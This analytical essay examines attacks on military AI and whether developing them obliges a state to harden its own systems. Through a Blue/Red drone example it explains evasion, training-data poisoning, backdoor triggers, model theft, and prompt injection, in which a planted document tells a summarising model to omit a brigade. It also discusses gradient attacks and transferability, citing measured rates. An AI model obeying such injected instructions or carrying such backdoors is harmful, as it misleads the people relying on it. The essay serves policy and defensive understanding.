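# Attacking enemy AI and hardening one's own: the dual-use problem in military AI

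## Military AI, attacks on it, and the two meanings of dual-use

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that once required human judgement, such as picking out vehicles in drone images, forecasting when spare parts will run short, or steering a drone after its radio link has failed. Most of it uses machine learning, in which a program learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Armed forces already use programs that classify images, and Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, considers them well suited to a central role in surveillance and targeting over the next decade. She reports that developers train such programs on thousands of drone-camera videos of successful strikes.

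An armed force that relies on these programs gives its opponent a reason to attack them. Researchers call the study of such attacks adversarial machine learning. Soldiers and officials more often say counter-AI, though they do not agree on what the term means. A force can use the same techniques to break the enemy's AI or to find weaknesses in its own.

### Why a learned model is hard to patch

When an ordinary program has a bug, a programmer can usually find the faulty line, rewrite it and send out a patch. A learned system instead relies on a model, which consists largely of adjustable numbers called parameters. Lohn (2020), in *Hacking AI*, a primer for policymakers, puts their number at anywhere from a few to hundreds of billions. During training, a computer runs the model on many examples and adjusts the parameters until its answers fit them. A model trained to recognize tanks learns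 whatever patterns in the photographs help it answer correctly, without anyone writing down what a tank looks like. Those patterns may be tracks and a turret, but they may also be mud if most of the tanks in the photographs stood in it.

Lohn demonstrates the consequence with a photograph of Healy Hall, a building at Georgetown University. A common image-recognition model labelled it a castle with 85.8 percent confidence. He then used openly published techniques to make a series of changes too small to notice easily, and the model labelled the new picture a triceratops with 99.9 percent confidence. The code ran as designed both times, and no programmer had made a mistake. More training might correct the label for that picture, but Lohn says even the best models have a seemingly infinite supply of such imperfections.

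Kunertova, by contrast, argues that military AI brings no new kinds of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks, only greater consequences. She has a good case when it comes to how attackers get in, since stealing a file from a supplier's laboratory is old-fashioned espionage whatever the file contains. Her claim fits the Healy Hall picture less well, because the attacker there doesn't break into anything and the defender has no line of code to correct.

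### Two forces and five kinds of attack

The standard catalogue of attacks on AI is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It sorts attacks first by the type of AI system and then by the attacker's aim. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) finds this scheme too complex for practitioners and points out that one attack, model poisoning, appears in it under three different numbers. The military debate requires only a handful of these attack types, and one example can illustrate them all.

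Suppose two opposing forces, Blue and Red, each fly drones over the other's territory, and each has trained a model to mark armoured vehicles in the images. (Nick Starck, David Bierbrauer and Paul Maxwell, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, use a one-sided version of this example.) Blue's artillery fires at what Blue's model marks once an analyst agrees, so Red wants that model to fail.

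Red's simplest option is *evasion*, which means altering the input of a deployed model, rather than the model itself, so that it gives a wrong answer. If Red knows that Blue trained its model on tanks in desert camouflage, it can repaint its own tanks in woodland colours. It could also compute a pattern that fools the model. In The Cipher Brief's *Counter AI may be the most important AI battlefront*, a former CIA official imagines a pattern on vehicles that leads a drone to class them as civilian infrastructure. Red needs at least control over the input, which it has because it owns the tanks. If Red can also observe the model's answers, it can aim for a particular mistake, such as getting a tank classed as a bus instead of just missed.

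*Poisoning* happens earlier, when Red alters the data Blue's model learns from so that the finished model misbehaves. In the Modern War Institute's example, Red paints a red star on every armoured vehicle it expects Blue to photograph in peacetime, and Blue's model learns that enemy armour has red stars. When war comes, Red sends its tanks out without stars so that the model misses them. Red could also paint stars on civilian vehicles to draw Blue's fire onto civilians. Red need not break into anything to influence the training data; Lohn notes that developers often start from public data, which an attacker can alter. The star trick is fragile because it depends on Blue having few photographs of unmarked tanks and on no analyst wondering about the stars.

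A model that fails all the time will probably fail Blue's acceptance tests. A *backdoor* avoids this, because the hidden behaviour appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Lohn gives the hypothetical example of a supply system that sends Syria half the usual tank oil whenever more than 10,000 screws went to Kazakhstan the month before. Similarly, Blue's vehicle model might find every tank in every test and miss only those with a certain arrangement of shapes on the turret. Red would need access first to the training data or the model itself, and later to the scene in front of the camera, to display the trigger.

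Red may prefer to copy the model. One method of *model theft* is to send different vehicles past Blue's drones and record which ones provoke a response, until Red can build a close imitation. This takes time, and Red would probably lose vehicles. Red can also capture a drone that carries the model on board, or steal the parameters from the company that made it. The experts whom Kunertova consulted put espionage in suppliers' laboratories among the four most likely hostile acts against military AI. Lohn considers theft serious mainly because a copy makes the other attacks easier. Red can use a related technique, the inference attack, to learn whether a given photograph was in the training data, and so perhaps whether Blue has secret pictures of Red's newest vehicle.

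The last kind of attack targets language models, which read and write text. Blue's intelligence staff might use one to summarise captured documents. Red then plants a document containing a sentence that tells the model to leave a certain brigade out of the summary. Engineers call such *hidden instructions* prompt injection. They work because the model receives its instructions and the documents as one stream of text, with no reliable sign of which words it should follow. Red doesn't need to know anything about the model's parameters, as long as it can get its text in front of the model. The former CIA official in The Cipher Brief says prompt injection is widely acknowledged as the top risk for language-model applications.

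The line between poisoning a model and misleading it blurs when a system looks up stored documents before it answers. Many systems do this, and a false document in the store spoils their answers without changing any of the model's parameters. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) reads NIST's definition of poisoning as covering data that a running system takes in, as well as training data. Limiting the term to training data preserves the distinction between corrupting a model and misleading it.

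Tanks are the easiest example to picture, but there are others. In The Forge, an Australian Defence website, Shaza Arif mentions evasion attacks on radar and the poisoning of models that use sonar to distinguish friendly ships from hostile ones.

### How much the attacker knows

Researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the target. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker knows both the model's architecture (its internal layout) and its parameters. A grey-box attacker knows part of this, perhaps the architecture but not the parameters, or has similar training data. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the model's outputs.

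White-box knowledge is so useful because it lets an evader attack a model using gradients, which are also used to train it. Let *L(θ, x, y)* be the error that a model with parameters *θ* makes on an image *x* whose correct label is *y*. Training looks for a *θ* that makes *L* small over many images. A white-box evader holds *θ* fixed and looks for an alteration *δ*, no larger than some limit *ε*, that makes *L(θ, x + δ, y)* large. The gradients measure how the error responds to a small change, in the parameters for training and in the pixels for the attack. Lohn's triceratops came from an attack of this type, with a limit on how much any pixel could change.

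An attacker who lacks the target model's parameters can train a surrogate that approximates the target and design the attack against the surrogate. The attack may also succeed against the real target, which researchers call transfer. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes the same approach for poisoning. It treats white-box poisoning, which is often infeasible in practice, as a worst-case benchmark.

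Blue therefore has white-box knowledge of its own model and usually starts with black-box knowledge of Red's. Capturing a drone can quickly give Blue white-box knowledge of Red's model, as can Red's use of an openly published model. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (2025) notes that white-box knowledge is normally limited to a model's own developers, but that open-source models are particularly exposed. The published research may give a skewed picture of the danger, however, because most of the attacks in it rely on gradients, and *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cautions that practical attackers may not use them.

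### Attacks on the model and attacks on what surrounds it

Red has other ways to stop Blue's drones from finding its tanks. It can hack the computers that store the images, jam the radio link or fire a missile at the data centre. Such an attack belongs with the five above if it would work less well against a system without a learned model. A missile would stop any software running in the data centre, and jamming a video link cuts off a human pilot's view as well as a machine's. The computed pattern on the turret, however, works only because of what a particular model learned. Camouflage nets and inflatable decoys fall in between, since they can fool both people and models.

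Hacking can fall on either side. An intruder in Blue's server might wipe the disks, or might quietly change the labels on the training photographs. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a briefing for the US military research agency DARPA, deals with this by sorting attacks both by their means and by their effect. His grid, with cases from the Blue and Red example, looks like this:

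| | Ordinary cyber or electronic effect | Effect on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Hacking or electronic warfare as the means** | Red jams the video link of Blue's drone | Red breaks into Blue's server and relabels the training photographs |
| **AI techniques as the means** | Red uses a language model to write a virus for Blue's fuel depots | Red paints a computed pattern on its tanks |

SABER, which tests American battlefield AI by attacking it, covers only the right-hand column. The fuel-depot case, in which AI is the weapon and the target is an ordinary computer, is the one newcomers most often confuse with the others.

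Military planners pay less attention to such boundaries. According to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025), China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) divides the target into data, algorithms and computing power, and its newspaper recommends attacking all three at once. Strikes on data centres count as "hard kill", and floods of electromagnetic noise as "soft kill". An American opinion piece, C4ISRNET's *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025), likewise groups polluting language models with using radio-frequency weapons against hardware. This grouping makes sense for a commander who wants to disable the enemy's AI, but it is less helpful for understanding what an attacker learns about its own weaknesses. A force that practises bombing data centres learns that its own need physical protection and backup power, but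 practising fooling vision models can teach it about weaknesses in those models, possibly including its own.

### What "counter-AI" means

In DARPA's *SABER*, counter-AI techniques are the tools of a red team, a group authorized to attack its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. An Army colonel quoted by AFCEA, a military communications association, used the term in the same sense when he said that the Army's usual red-teaming office had never worked "from a counter-AI perspective". The PLA's "counter-AI warfare" uses many of the same techniques against the enemy. A commentator in The Forge likewise urges Australia to prioritize breaking adversaries' AI over building the best AI of its own.

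The US Army added a further meaning in August 2024, when it announced an effort called "Counter AI". Breaking Defense's *Break and counter* (2024) called it "more of a defensive initiative" aimed at keeping the Army's own algorithms secure. Federal News Network's *Army wraps up 100-day sprint, plots next steps for AI* described it as preparation against adversaries' use of AI, which is a different job from protecting the Army's own. Jennifer Swanson, the official both outlets quoted, mentioned both aims in a single sentence.

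A US Defense Department information centre received a question about "counter-artificial intelligence offensive tools", which could mean offensive tools for use against AI or ways to counter offensive AI. Payne, Friar and Smedley (2024), in *Counter-AI Offensive Tools and Techniques*, took it mostly in the second sense and answered that the best counter to offensive AI tools is defensive AI tools. The Cipher Brief's author calls for "offensive capabilities", but his example is red teams testing one's own systems. The consultancy Booz Allen uses the term for misleading an attacker's AI agent through the material it reads, an attacking technique used for defence.

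DARPA and the PLA agree that the technical core of counter-AI is a set of techniques for deceiving, corrupting, copying or disabling an AI system, whoever owns it. Defending against an enemy's use of AI is a separate task, even when an armed force also calls it counter-AI.

### Two senses of dual-use

*Dual-use* usually describes a technology with both civilian and military applications. In machine vision, for example, a program that recognises lorries for a self-driving car can be adapted to recognise them for a drone. Attacks on AI can also have both civilian and military uses. In 2019 the Chinese company Tencent demonstrated three attacks on Tesla cars. Lohn recounts that one used a small sticker on the road to make a car veer.

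In the second sense, which is the one that matters for counter-AI, a dual-use technique serves both attack and defence. RealSafe, from the Chinese firm RealAI, automatically builds test cases that try to fool a model and checks how well the model holds up. If Blue runs such a program on its own vehicle model, it measures *robustness*, the model's ability to keep performing when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. The results can guide *hardening*, which means any change to the model or to the procedures around it that makes attacks fail more often or do less harm. If Blue runs the same program on a copy of Red's model, it is developing a weapon. Defense One points out that RealSafe and similar Chinese products are sold as defence but also sharpen the skills needed to attack an opponent's algorithms. The second use is usually harder, because Blue can read its own model's parameters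 but must usually guess at Red's.

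## The argument that attack must be matched by defence

Some argue that a state which develops attacks on AI must also harden its own, since the same program can test Blue's vehicle model and help to break Red's. This claim can mean three quite different things, and evidence for the weakest version may not support the strongest.

### Three versions of the claim

The mildest version of the argument is that developing attacks reveals flaws in one's own models. If Blue's engineers spend a year fooling vehicle models, they will probably learn something about how Blue's own model fails. This *learning claim* describes what happens in a laboratory and does not imply that anyone must act on what they learn.

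The *added-reason claim* is that developing attacks gives Blue more reason to harden its systems than it would otherwise have. Because the claim is comparative, an argument for it must show that the attack programme strengthens Blue's reason to harden, not just that Blue ought to harden.

The *precondition claim* is that Blue should not develop or use an attack until its own systems resist it. Only this version of the argument can require Blue to hold back an attack that works.

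### Who argues for which version

The Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 report from Harvard, states the learning claim clearly. It argues that an American attack programme would teach the military how to harden its own systems, because each successful attack shows how a protection failed. It urges the United States to try its attacks on its own systems once it has built them, since American forces are unlikely to meet an AI attack in battle until they are already at war with an advanced opponent. The report also gives a second benefit of building attacks, which is that they would turn China's investment in AI into a weakness, much as jamming did with radar. It therefore treats the learning claim as a reason to go ahead with attacks and does not use it to restrain them.

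The US National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body that published its final report in 2021, wanted much more hardening, but it based its case on what adversaries and criminals were doing, not on any American attack programme. In the report's chapter *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, the commission complained that engineers had, with rare exceptions, treated the protection of AI systems as an afterthought. It cited a survey in which only three of 28 organizations had the right tools to secure their machine learning. It recommended red teams that "assume an offensive posture" towards the government's own systems, and a national framework for "AI assurance", its term for the science of protecting AI, as distinct from "counter-AI", the science of attacking it.

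The former CIA official writing in The Cipher Brief argues that defence alone is not enough and calls for a counter-AI strategy with defensive, offensive and strategic parts. Since the offensive part consists of red teams, the argument is in effect that good defence requires skill in attack. This is close to the learning claim, but the official gives no reason to think that a state takes on a further duty by attacking others.

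Some advocates of attack hardly mention defence. Chuck de Caro, in C4ISRNET, calls for a doctrine of AI countermeasures against China and compares it to chaff, the strips of aluminium foil that the physicist Joan Curran developed to blind German radar. He grants in passing that the misleading material he would feed to Chinese language models could also reach the "air gapped" systems that American intelligence agencies use. These systems have no connection to the internet, but they could take in the material when they update from online sources. He doesn't ask who would protect them. National Defense Magazine predicted an endless contest in which the United States and its adversaries protect their own AI while they develop ways to attack each other's. It didn't make either activity a condition of the other.

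The essay in The Forge that urges Australia to break its adversaries' AI comes closer to putting defence first. Its author sorts countries into three schools, with "defensive resilience" in Britain and the United States, "offensive dominance" in China and Russia, and a hybrid in Israel and Singapore. These labels are rather neat, given that the countries keep most of this work secret. The author recommends the hybrid for Australia, as a balanced posture with resilience as the foundation and selected attacks on top, but would not require Australia to pass a test of its own defences before it attacked.

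None of these writers defends the precondition claim outright. Lohn comes closest. He argues that the United States is among the countries best placed to benefit from AI and therefore has the most to lose if the technology is vulnerable, and he finds that the benefits of attacking other countries' AI often do not outweigh the drawbacks. He suggests that restraint may be wise, partly because it could help the government win over the AI researchers it hopes to recruit. He doesn't say that hardening must come before attack, and he is pessimistic about hardening. Still, someone who accepted the precondition claim and shared his pessimism would reach roughly the same conclusion, because Blue would never meet the condition for attacking.

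The precondition claim is also worded too strictly. Blue can't test whether its vehicle model resists a pattern painted on a turret until somebody has made the pattern, so a ban on developing attacks would prevent the test. A workable version would let Blue build the attack in a laboratory and try it on its own models, but forbid Blue to field it until those models resist it. That resistance can't have to be complete. The Belfer Center report says that no state-of-the-art method yields an unattackable system, and if that is right, requiring complete resistance would amount to a permanent ban. The requirement should be that the attack fails often enough, or does little enough harm, given the analyst who checks the model's answers and any second sensor that might contradict it.

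### Four premises

Suppose Blue has computed a pattern that makes Red's drones overlook Blue's tanks. The argument that this gives Blue a reason to harden its own vehicle-detection model depends on four premises.

One premise is that Blue's model shares the flaw. If the pattern has no effect on it, Red gains nothing by copying the pattern onto its own tanks. The Belfer Center report makes the same point, that an attack can be turned back on the country that built it only if that country or an ally uses a similar system. Including allies makes this condition much easier to meet. In *AI and Warfare*, another chapter of the 2021 report, NSCAI urged the United States and its allies to make their military AI work together, which may give them more systems in common. The Belfer Center report also expects different branches of a single force to reuse the same expensive datasets, so one flaw could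 turn up in many models. How often an attack on one model transfers to another has to be measured by experiment.

Red must also find or obtain the attack. It might steal the pattern, photograph it on a tank or discover something equivalent. The Belfer Center report gives an example in which secrecy barely helps. A country trains a model to recognize an adversary's aircraft by their radar signatures, keeps the data encrypted and detects every intruder. Because the adversary owns the aircraft, it can still collect a similar dataset and use it to work out an attack. Red is also becoming more likely to capture equipment with the model on board, since battlefield radio links often can't support a connection to a distant data centre and more equipment now carries its own model.

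The third premise is that Blue depends on the model enough for its failure to matter. The commission expected dependence to grow. It wrote that military advantage would rest on data, algorithms, and AI-enabled networks and weapons, and wanted an "AI-ready" Defense Department by 2025. But a force can use AI without depending on it. The Belfer Center report notes that a social network that uses a model to filter extremist posts is no worse off after a successful attack on the filter than if it had never installed one. The same might be true of Blue's vehicle model as long as analysts still look at every image. If Blue has reassigned the analysts, a model that misses tanks leaves it worse off than before it had the model, and a model that marks buses as tanks can do even more harm.

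Finally, hardening has to be affordable and leave the system useful. A separate article in The Forge warns that putting a human back in the loop can remove the speed that made a decision-support system worth having. It recommends several independent channels, so that an attack on one doesn't disable the whole system. Blue might pair its cameras with radar, for instance, and would then have to buy, maintain and train people on both. Lohn writes that retraining a model generally costs more than finding a new attack on it, so Blue may have to pay for retraining repeatedly.

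The three versions of the claim lean on these premises to different degrees:

| | Learning claim | Added-reason claim | Precondition claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blue's systems share the flaw** | Needed | Needed, unless Blue's programme provokes a different attack | Needed |
| **Red will find or obtain the attack** | Not needed | Needed, with the same exception | Needed |
| **Blue depends on the systems** | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
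| **Hardening works at a tolerable cost** | Not needed | It must work to some extent; the cost decides whether Blue should act | Needed, or the rule becomes a ban |

The learning claim is easy to defend because it is modest. Blue could learn a great deal about a flaw that nobody can fix, or a flaw in a model that nobody relies on, without becoming any safer. The exception in the middle column matters because Red could respond to Blue's programme with an unrelated attack of its own. Blue's programme would then have made hardening more urgent even if Red never saw the turret pattern.

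The precondition claim also needs a fifth premise, that waiting harms Blue less than exposure would. While Blue hardens its model, Red's drones keep finding Blue's tanks, and a pattern that could have hidden them goes unused. A general at war might therefore accept the other four premises and still use the pattern immediately.

### If the opponent will attack anyway

Red may well be working on attacks whatever Blue does. The former CIA official in The Cipher Brief has no doubt that adversaries will target American AI, and Lohn, despite his interest in restraint, concedes that they will make their own decisions about it. If so, Blue needs to harden its AI because it depends on it, whether or not it has an attack programme. A 2019 commentary in War on the Rocks, an American defence website, follows this reasoning. It criticised the Pentagon's Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team for having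 no explicit mandate to work out how to detect and counter attempts to deceive machine learning, and called for every later project to have one. The reason it gave was that the department was adopting machine learning, which would have applied even if the department had never attacked anyone's AI.

The Belfer Center report turns this into an argument about secrecy. A state that discovers a flaw in ordinary software must choose between telling the maker, who can patch it, and keeping quiet to exploit it, which is dangerous because someone else may find the flaw too. The report argues that learned models differ because everybody already knows they are vulnerable and nobody can patch them. An opponent therefore has a strong incentive to attack regardless of what Blue does, so Blue reveals little by attacking too.

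Some simple arithmetic shows how much this objection proves. Let *p* be the chance that Red uses an attack that would work on Blue's unhardened model, *D* the damage it would do, *r* the share of that damage that hardening would prevent, and *C* the full cost of hardening, including lost speed and accuracy. Blue should harden if

*p × r × D > C*

Dependence affects *D*, while the shared flaw and Red's ability to get hold of an attack both affect *p*. In an invented example, *D* is 100, *r* is one half and *C* is 20. If *p* is 0.3 without an attack programme, hardening is worth only 15, less than it costs, so Blue should not do it. If the programme raises *p* to 0.5, hardening is worth 25 and Blue should do it. But if Red is almost certain to attack anyway and *p* starts at 0.9, hardening is already worth 45, and a rise to 0.95 adds only 2.5, which doesn't change Blue's decision.

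So the objection succeeds against the claim that Blue must harden *because* it attacks, since a state that depends on AI and faces a capable opponent has to harden anyway. Whether the added-reason claim still matters in practice depends on how far *p* was from certainty to begin with.

Learned models may be easier to protect than talk of unpatchable flaws suggests. If nothing could protect them, hardening would be pointless no matter who had caused the danger. The Belfer Center report does not take that position, and most of its recommendations are ways to make attacks harder to carry out and to limit the damage. The report also distinguishes between a flaw that the opponent can already exploit and one that it could not exploit alone. Red's engineers may know that vehicle models are fragile in general and still have no attack that works on Blue's. An attack that leaks from Blue's laboratory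 could then give them one.

A leak is the most familiar way for that to happen. The US National Security Agency kept EternalBlue, an exploit for ordinary software, to itself instead of reporting the flaw. Attackers later used it in WannaCry and NotPetya, and the Belfer Center report cites it as a warning for anyone who builds attacks on AI. The comparison is imperfect because EternalBlue worked on widely used software, while an attack on one army's vehicle model may be of little use against another's.

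Red can also learn from an attack when Blue uses it. A pattern on a turret is in plain view, and Red can photograph it, capture the tank and test the photographs on its own model. The Belfer Center report predicts that armed forces will save their attacks for moments of extreme importance, partly so that the opponent doesn't realize its systems are compromised. If they do, Blue's programme may add little to the danger for years and then a lot in a single battle.

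Attacking Red's AI could provoke retaliation even if nothing leaks. Red might have left Blue's AI alone, out of lack of interest or fear of starting a conflict, but change its mind once Blue interferes with Red's. The Forge's essay warns that early strikes on an opponent's AI risk uncontrolled escalation and weaken the norms that might have limited such conflict. Lohn hopes that norms could at least protect civilian systems and critical infrastructure, even if states ignored them for military AI in wartime. There would be less reason for that hope if the states with the most to lose attacked first. The concern about retaliation deserves less weight if Red would have attacked anyway.

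The last reply holds even if *p* doesn't change. A force that has never studied attacks on AI can say it didn't know how badly its models fail. Blue can no longer say this once its own engineers have made a common type of vehicle model overlook a tank and have seen Blue's model make the same mistake. This changes who is to blame if Blue sends the model to war unaltered. It may also change the calculation, since a precise description of a flaw can make hardening cheaper or more effective. Of the four replies, this seems the hardest to dismiss because it doesn't require guessing what Red will do. It assumes, however, that the people who found the flaw tell the people who run the model.

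### Whether attack can replace defence

A government might accept that its AI is vulnerable and still prefer to spend its money on attack. If Blue can disable Red's AI first, or deter Red from attacking, perhaps it can leave its own models as they are. Blue would then be trying to lower *p* instead of paying *C*. With the figures above, it would have to keep *p* below 0.4.

Lohn mentions that the ability to attack AI might help by keeping adversaries from fielding worrisome AI weapons. The "offensive dominance" that The Forge's essay attributes to China and Russia likewise aims to poison, steal or sabotage a rival's models before they enter service. Suppose Blue does this perfectly and Red's drones never identify a tank. Blue's crews are safer, but Blue's own vehicle model is as easy to fool as before. Red can still fool it with paint and a pattern that it may have computed years earlier,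 even if Red has no working AI on the day of the battle. To protect its own models by striking first, Blue would have to find and attack every laboratory in which Red designs its attacks.

Offensive operations can support defence without replacing it. *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, from Georgetown's CSET, argues that a state facing an imminent threat may do best to break into the adversary's networks, learn what the adversary can do and harden itself against that. The intrusion is valuable here because hardening follows it. The paper also warns that the target may see the intrusion as an even greater threat. By breaking in to protect itself, Blue could therefore make the attack it fears more likely.

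Secrecy makes deterrence difficult. Blue can deter Red only with an attack that Red believes in, and the surest way to convince Red is to show it the attack, which lets Red study it. Blue can hint at the attack without giving details, but Red may not believe the hints. Blue must also be able to notice when Red has attacked its AI. According to the Belfer Center report, AI attacks will be difficult, if not impossible, to detect in battle. A model that misses a tank because of a pattern designed to fool it looks much like one that misses it because of fog. States may still hold back because each knows that its own AI is as fragile as its rival's, but that would be deterrence by mutual vulnerability rather than by a superior attack.

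The better argument for substitution is about budgets. Suppose Blue can afford either to perfect the pattern that hides its tanks from Red's drones or to harden its own vehicle model, but not both. If Red's drones are killing Blue's crews every day and Blue's analysts can manage without their model, Blue should pay for the pattern. This is compatible with the added-reason claim, because Blue can have a real reason to harden its model and a stronger reason to spend the money on the pattern. It is harder to reconcile with the precondition claim, which would require Blue to keep the pattern in the laboratory until it had finished the less urgent work of hardening the model.

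### A state with no AI of its own

The example can include a third state, Green, which has tanks and soldiers but no military AI. Its analysts examine aerial photographs by eye. Red attacks Green with drones that use a learned model to find vehicles, and Green paints its tanks in patterns that cause the model to make errors.

Green has no AI models, so it has no flaws of its own to learn about. In the arithmetic *D* is zero, and nothing that Red steals, copies or works out for itself can give Green a reason to harden. Even under the precondition claim, Green can attack at once, because it has no system that could fail the test. Red can't deter Green by threatening to attack its AI in return, although it can threaten Green with missiles.

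The thought experiment shows that the duty to match attack with defence, if there is one, comes from dependence and grows with it. A rule of "harden first" would therefore be awkward for the states that lead in AI, because it would bind them most tightly and leave the least dependent states almost free. Lohn's remark that the United States has the most to lose is consistent with this. An American official could take it as a reason to harden, or as a reason to want everyone else to follow the rule too, which Green would have little reason to accept.

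Real states are rarely as free as Green. The Forge's essay describes Australia as far behind the leaders, with a research fund of 0.5 billion dollars over a decade for a range of new technologies. The essay proposes two measures, which it says need creativity and discipline but no technical breakthrough. The first is to deprive an opponent's models of data through jamming, radio silence and the removal of military doctrine from public sources. The second is to confuse them with decoys that fit no category and drones that imitate flocks of birds. Green could do much of this, but the essay admits that a full hybrid strategy would demand the same resources as developing AI itself. An attacker who wants to compute patterns instead of guessing at them needs a model to practise on and people who understand it. Green could leave such a model unhardened, because no soldier would rely on it, but it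 would still have to pay for the people and the computers.

Australia also depends on AI it doesn't control, such as the American software in its Ghost Bat drones, which fly alongside crewed aircraft. If an Australian attack spread beyond its target, it could harm Australia through an ally's model, even if Australia had built no model of its own. Green would be in the same position if its artillery used target lists from an ally, or if its supply officers used commercial software that contained a learned model. A government may not know how much its forces rely on such models.

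Green's immunity also has a drawback. The executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report* warns that defending against AI-capable adversaries without using AI invites disaster. The commission existed to promote American AI, so its warning is unsurprising, but Green's generals may come to the same view after repeated drone attacks. If they then buy drones that carry a model for recognising vehicles, Green's *D* will no longer be zero. By then Red will have had years to photograph Green's painted tanks, and it can try the same patterns on its own tanks.

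## Whether an attack on the enemy's AI also works on one's own

If Red photographs the pattern that hides Blue's tanks and paints a copy on its own tanks, Blue's drones may overlook them too. Blue can easily check this beforehand by running pictures of the pattern through its own model. The result depends a good deal on which model Blue's engineers used to compute the pattern.

### How an attack transfers

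An engineer who can't open the enemy's model designs her attack on a surrogate and hopes that it transfers. Call the model she worked on *f* and any other model *g*, and let *δₓ* be the alteration she computed on *f* for the image *x*. Over a set of test images, the rate of transfer is

*T(f → g)* = (number of images for which *g(x + δₓ)* ≠ *g(x)*) / (number of images)

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, defined transfer by the count on top of this fraction.

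Blue wants the rate to be high when *g* is Red's model, but when *g* is Blue's own model, the rate measures Blue's exposure. If Blue has captured a Red drone with the model on board, its engineers can work on that model directly, and the pattern they produce will almost certainly fool Red's model and may fool Blue's. Lohn compares his altered photograph of Healy Hall to this case, because he had an exact copy of the model he attacked. Without a captured drone, Blue needs a surrogate, and the easiest vehicle model for it to get is its own. A pattern developed on that model will almost certainly fool Blue's model and may fool Red's. Blue's attacks are therefore more likely to work against its own AI when it knows less about Red's.

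### Why separately trained models fail together

Papernot and colleagues measured transfer on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They split 50,000 training images into five sets with no overlap and trained a separate model on each. An attack built on one neural network fooled another at least 49 percent of the time. For logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, the rate was above 94 percent. They also tested attacks built on one kind of model against other kinds. Depending on the source of the attack, the neural network misread between 0.82 and 38.27 percent of the altered digits, while a decision tree, which works through a series of yes/no questions, misread between 47.20 and 89.29 percent.

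They then attacked commercial services run by Amazon and Google without knowing what models the companies used. They sent each service 800 queries and trained a logistic regression surrogate on the answers. Amazon's service misclassified 96.19 percent of the altered inputs and Google's 88.94 percent. These rates are high, but handwritten digits are an easy subject, and in the neural-network tests the team changed each pixel by up to almost a third of the range from black to white.

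Another early study, *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), found that transfer between models depends on the attacker's aim. Attacks that only needed to cause some wrong answer transferred fairly readily, but existing methods rarely produced transferable attacks that caused a specific wrong answer. The paper introduced a method that got a large proportion of these targeted attacks to transfer. Blue's hiding pattern is therefore more likely to work on Blue's own model than a pattern that makes Red's drones mistake a tank for a bus.

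The best-known explanation comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), which defines a feature as anything a model can compute from an image *x*. With two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature *φ* is useful if the average of *y · φ(x)* is above zero, meaning that it tends to point to the right label. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image. Some useful features predict the label well in ordinary photographs but are not robust, because a change too small for a person to see can make them point to the wrong label. Training rewards accuracy alone, so the model learns these features along with the ones people recognize, such as tails and ears.

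To test this, the researchers altered each training picture slightly until an ordinary model gave it a particular wrong label, then relabelled the picture to match. To a person, the new collection would look mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats. The researchers trained fresh models on it and tested them on normal, correctly labelled photographs. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, guessing would get about 10 percent right, and a normally trained model got 95.3 percent. A model trained on the altered pictures got 63.3 percent when the researchers picked the wrong labels at random, and 43.7 percent when every class had a fixed wrong label, so that everything visible in the training pictures pointed to the wrong answer. The invisible changes must therefore have carried real information about the classes.

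If so, two models trained on similar data will tend to learn the same fragile features, and an attack that flips those features in one model will flip them in the other. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five types of network on pictures altered to fool a ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network. The types that learned most from those pictures were also fooled most often by attacks built on ResNet-50. Five types is a small sample, and the researchers allow that other causes may also contribute. They also cite attacks that Preetum Nakkiran designed not to transfer. A new model learned nothing useful from these attacks, which fits the researchers' account and shows that an attack need not transfer.

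Blue's and Red's vehicle models may share fewer of these features than the laboratory models did. These experiments all compared models with the same task, whereas Blue's model is trained to detect Red's tanks and Red's is trained to detect Blue's. If Red copied Blue's pattern, the pattern would also have to work on a vehicle with a different shape. How much less the attack transfers depends on how much the two sides' tanks and training photographs differ.

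### What recent measurements show

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested many published attacks under the same conditions. They took 1,000 photographs, allowed each pixel value to change by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, and built the attacks on a ResNet-50. The table gives the percentage of altered photographs that each model misclassified.

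| Attack built on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | Swin | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FGSM** (a single step along the gradient) | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| **I-FGSM** (ten small steps) | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 15.7 | 7.5 |
| **GRA** (a later method designed to transfer) | 97.5 | 84.6 | 81.9 | 70.9 | 46.3 |

VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks like ResNet-50, while Swin and ViT are transformers, which process a picture differently. Every attack in the table transferred better to the convolutional networks. Blue would therefore be less exposed to an attack built on Red's model if the two forces used different types of network.

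Taking ten steps instead of one doubled the success rate on ResNet-50 and lowered it on all the other models. The longer search seems to fit the attack to peculiarities of ResNet-50, the only model it uses. This helps Blue if it has a copy of Red's model, because refining the pattern on that copy should also make it less dangerous to Blue's own model. If Blue has only a surrogate, it needs a method like GRA, which is designed to fool as many models as possible, probably including Blue's own.

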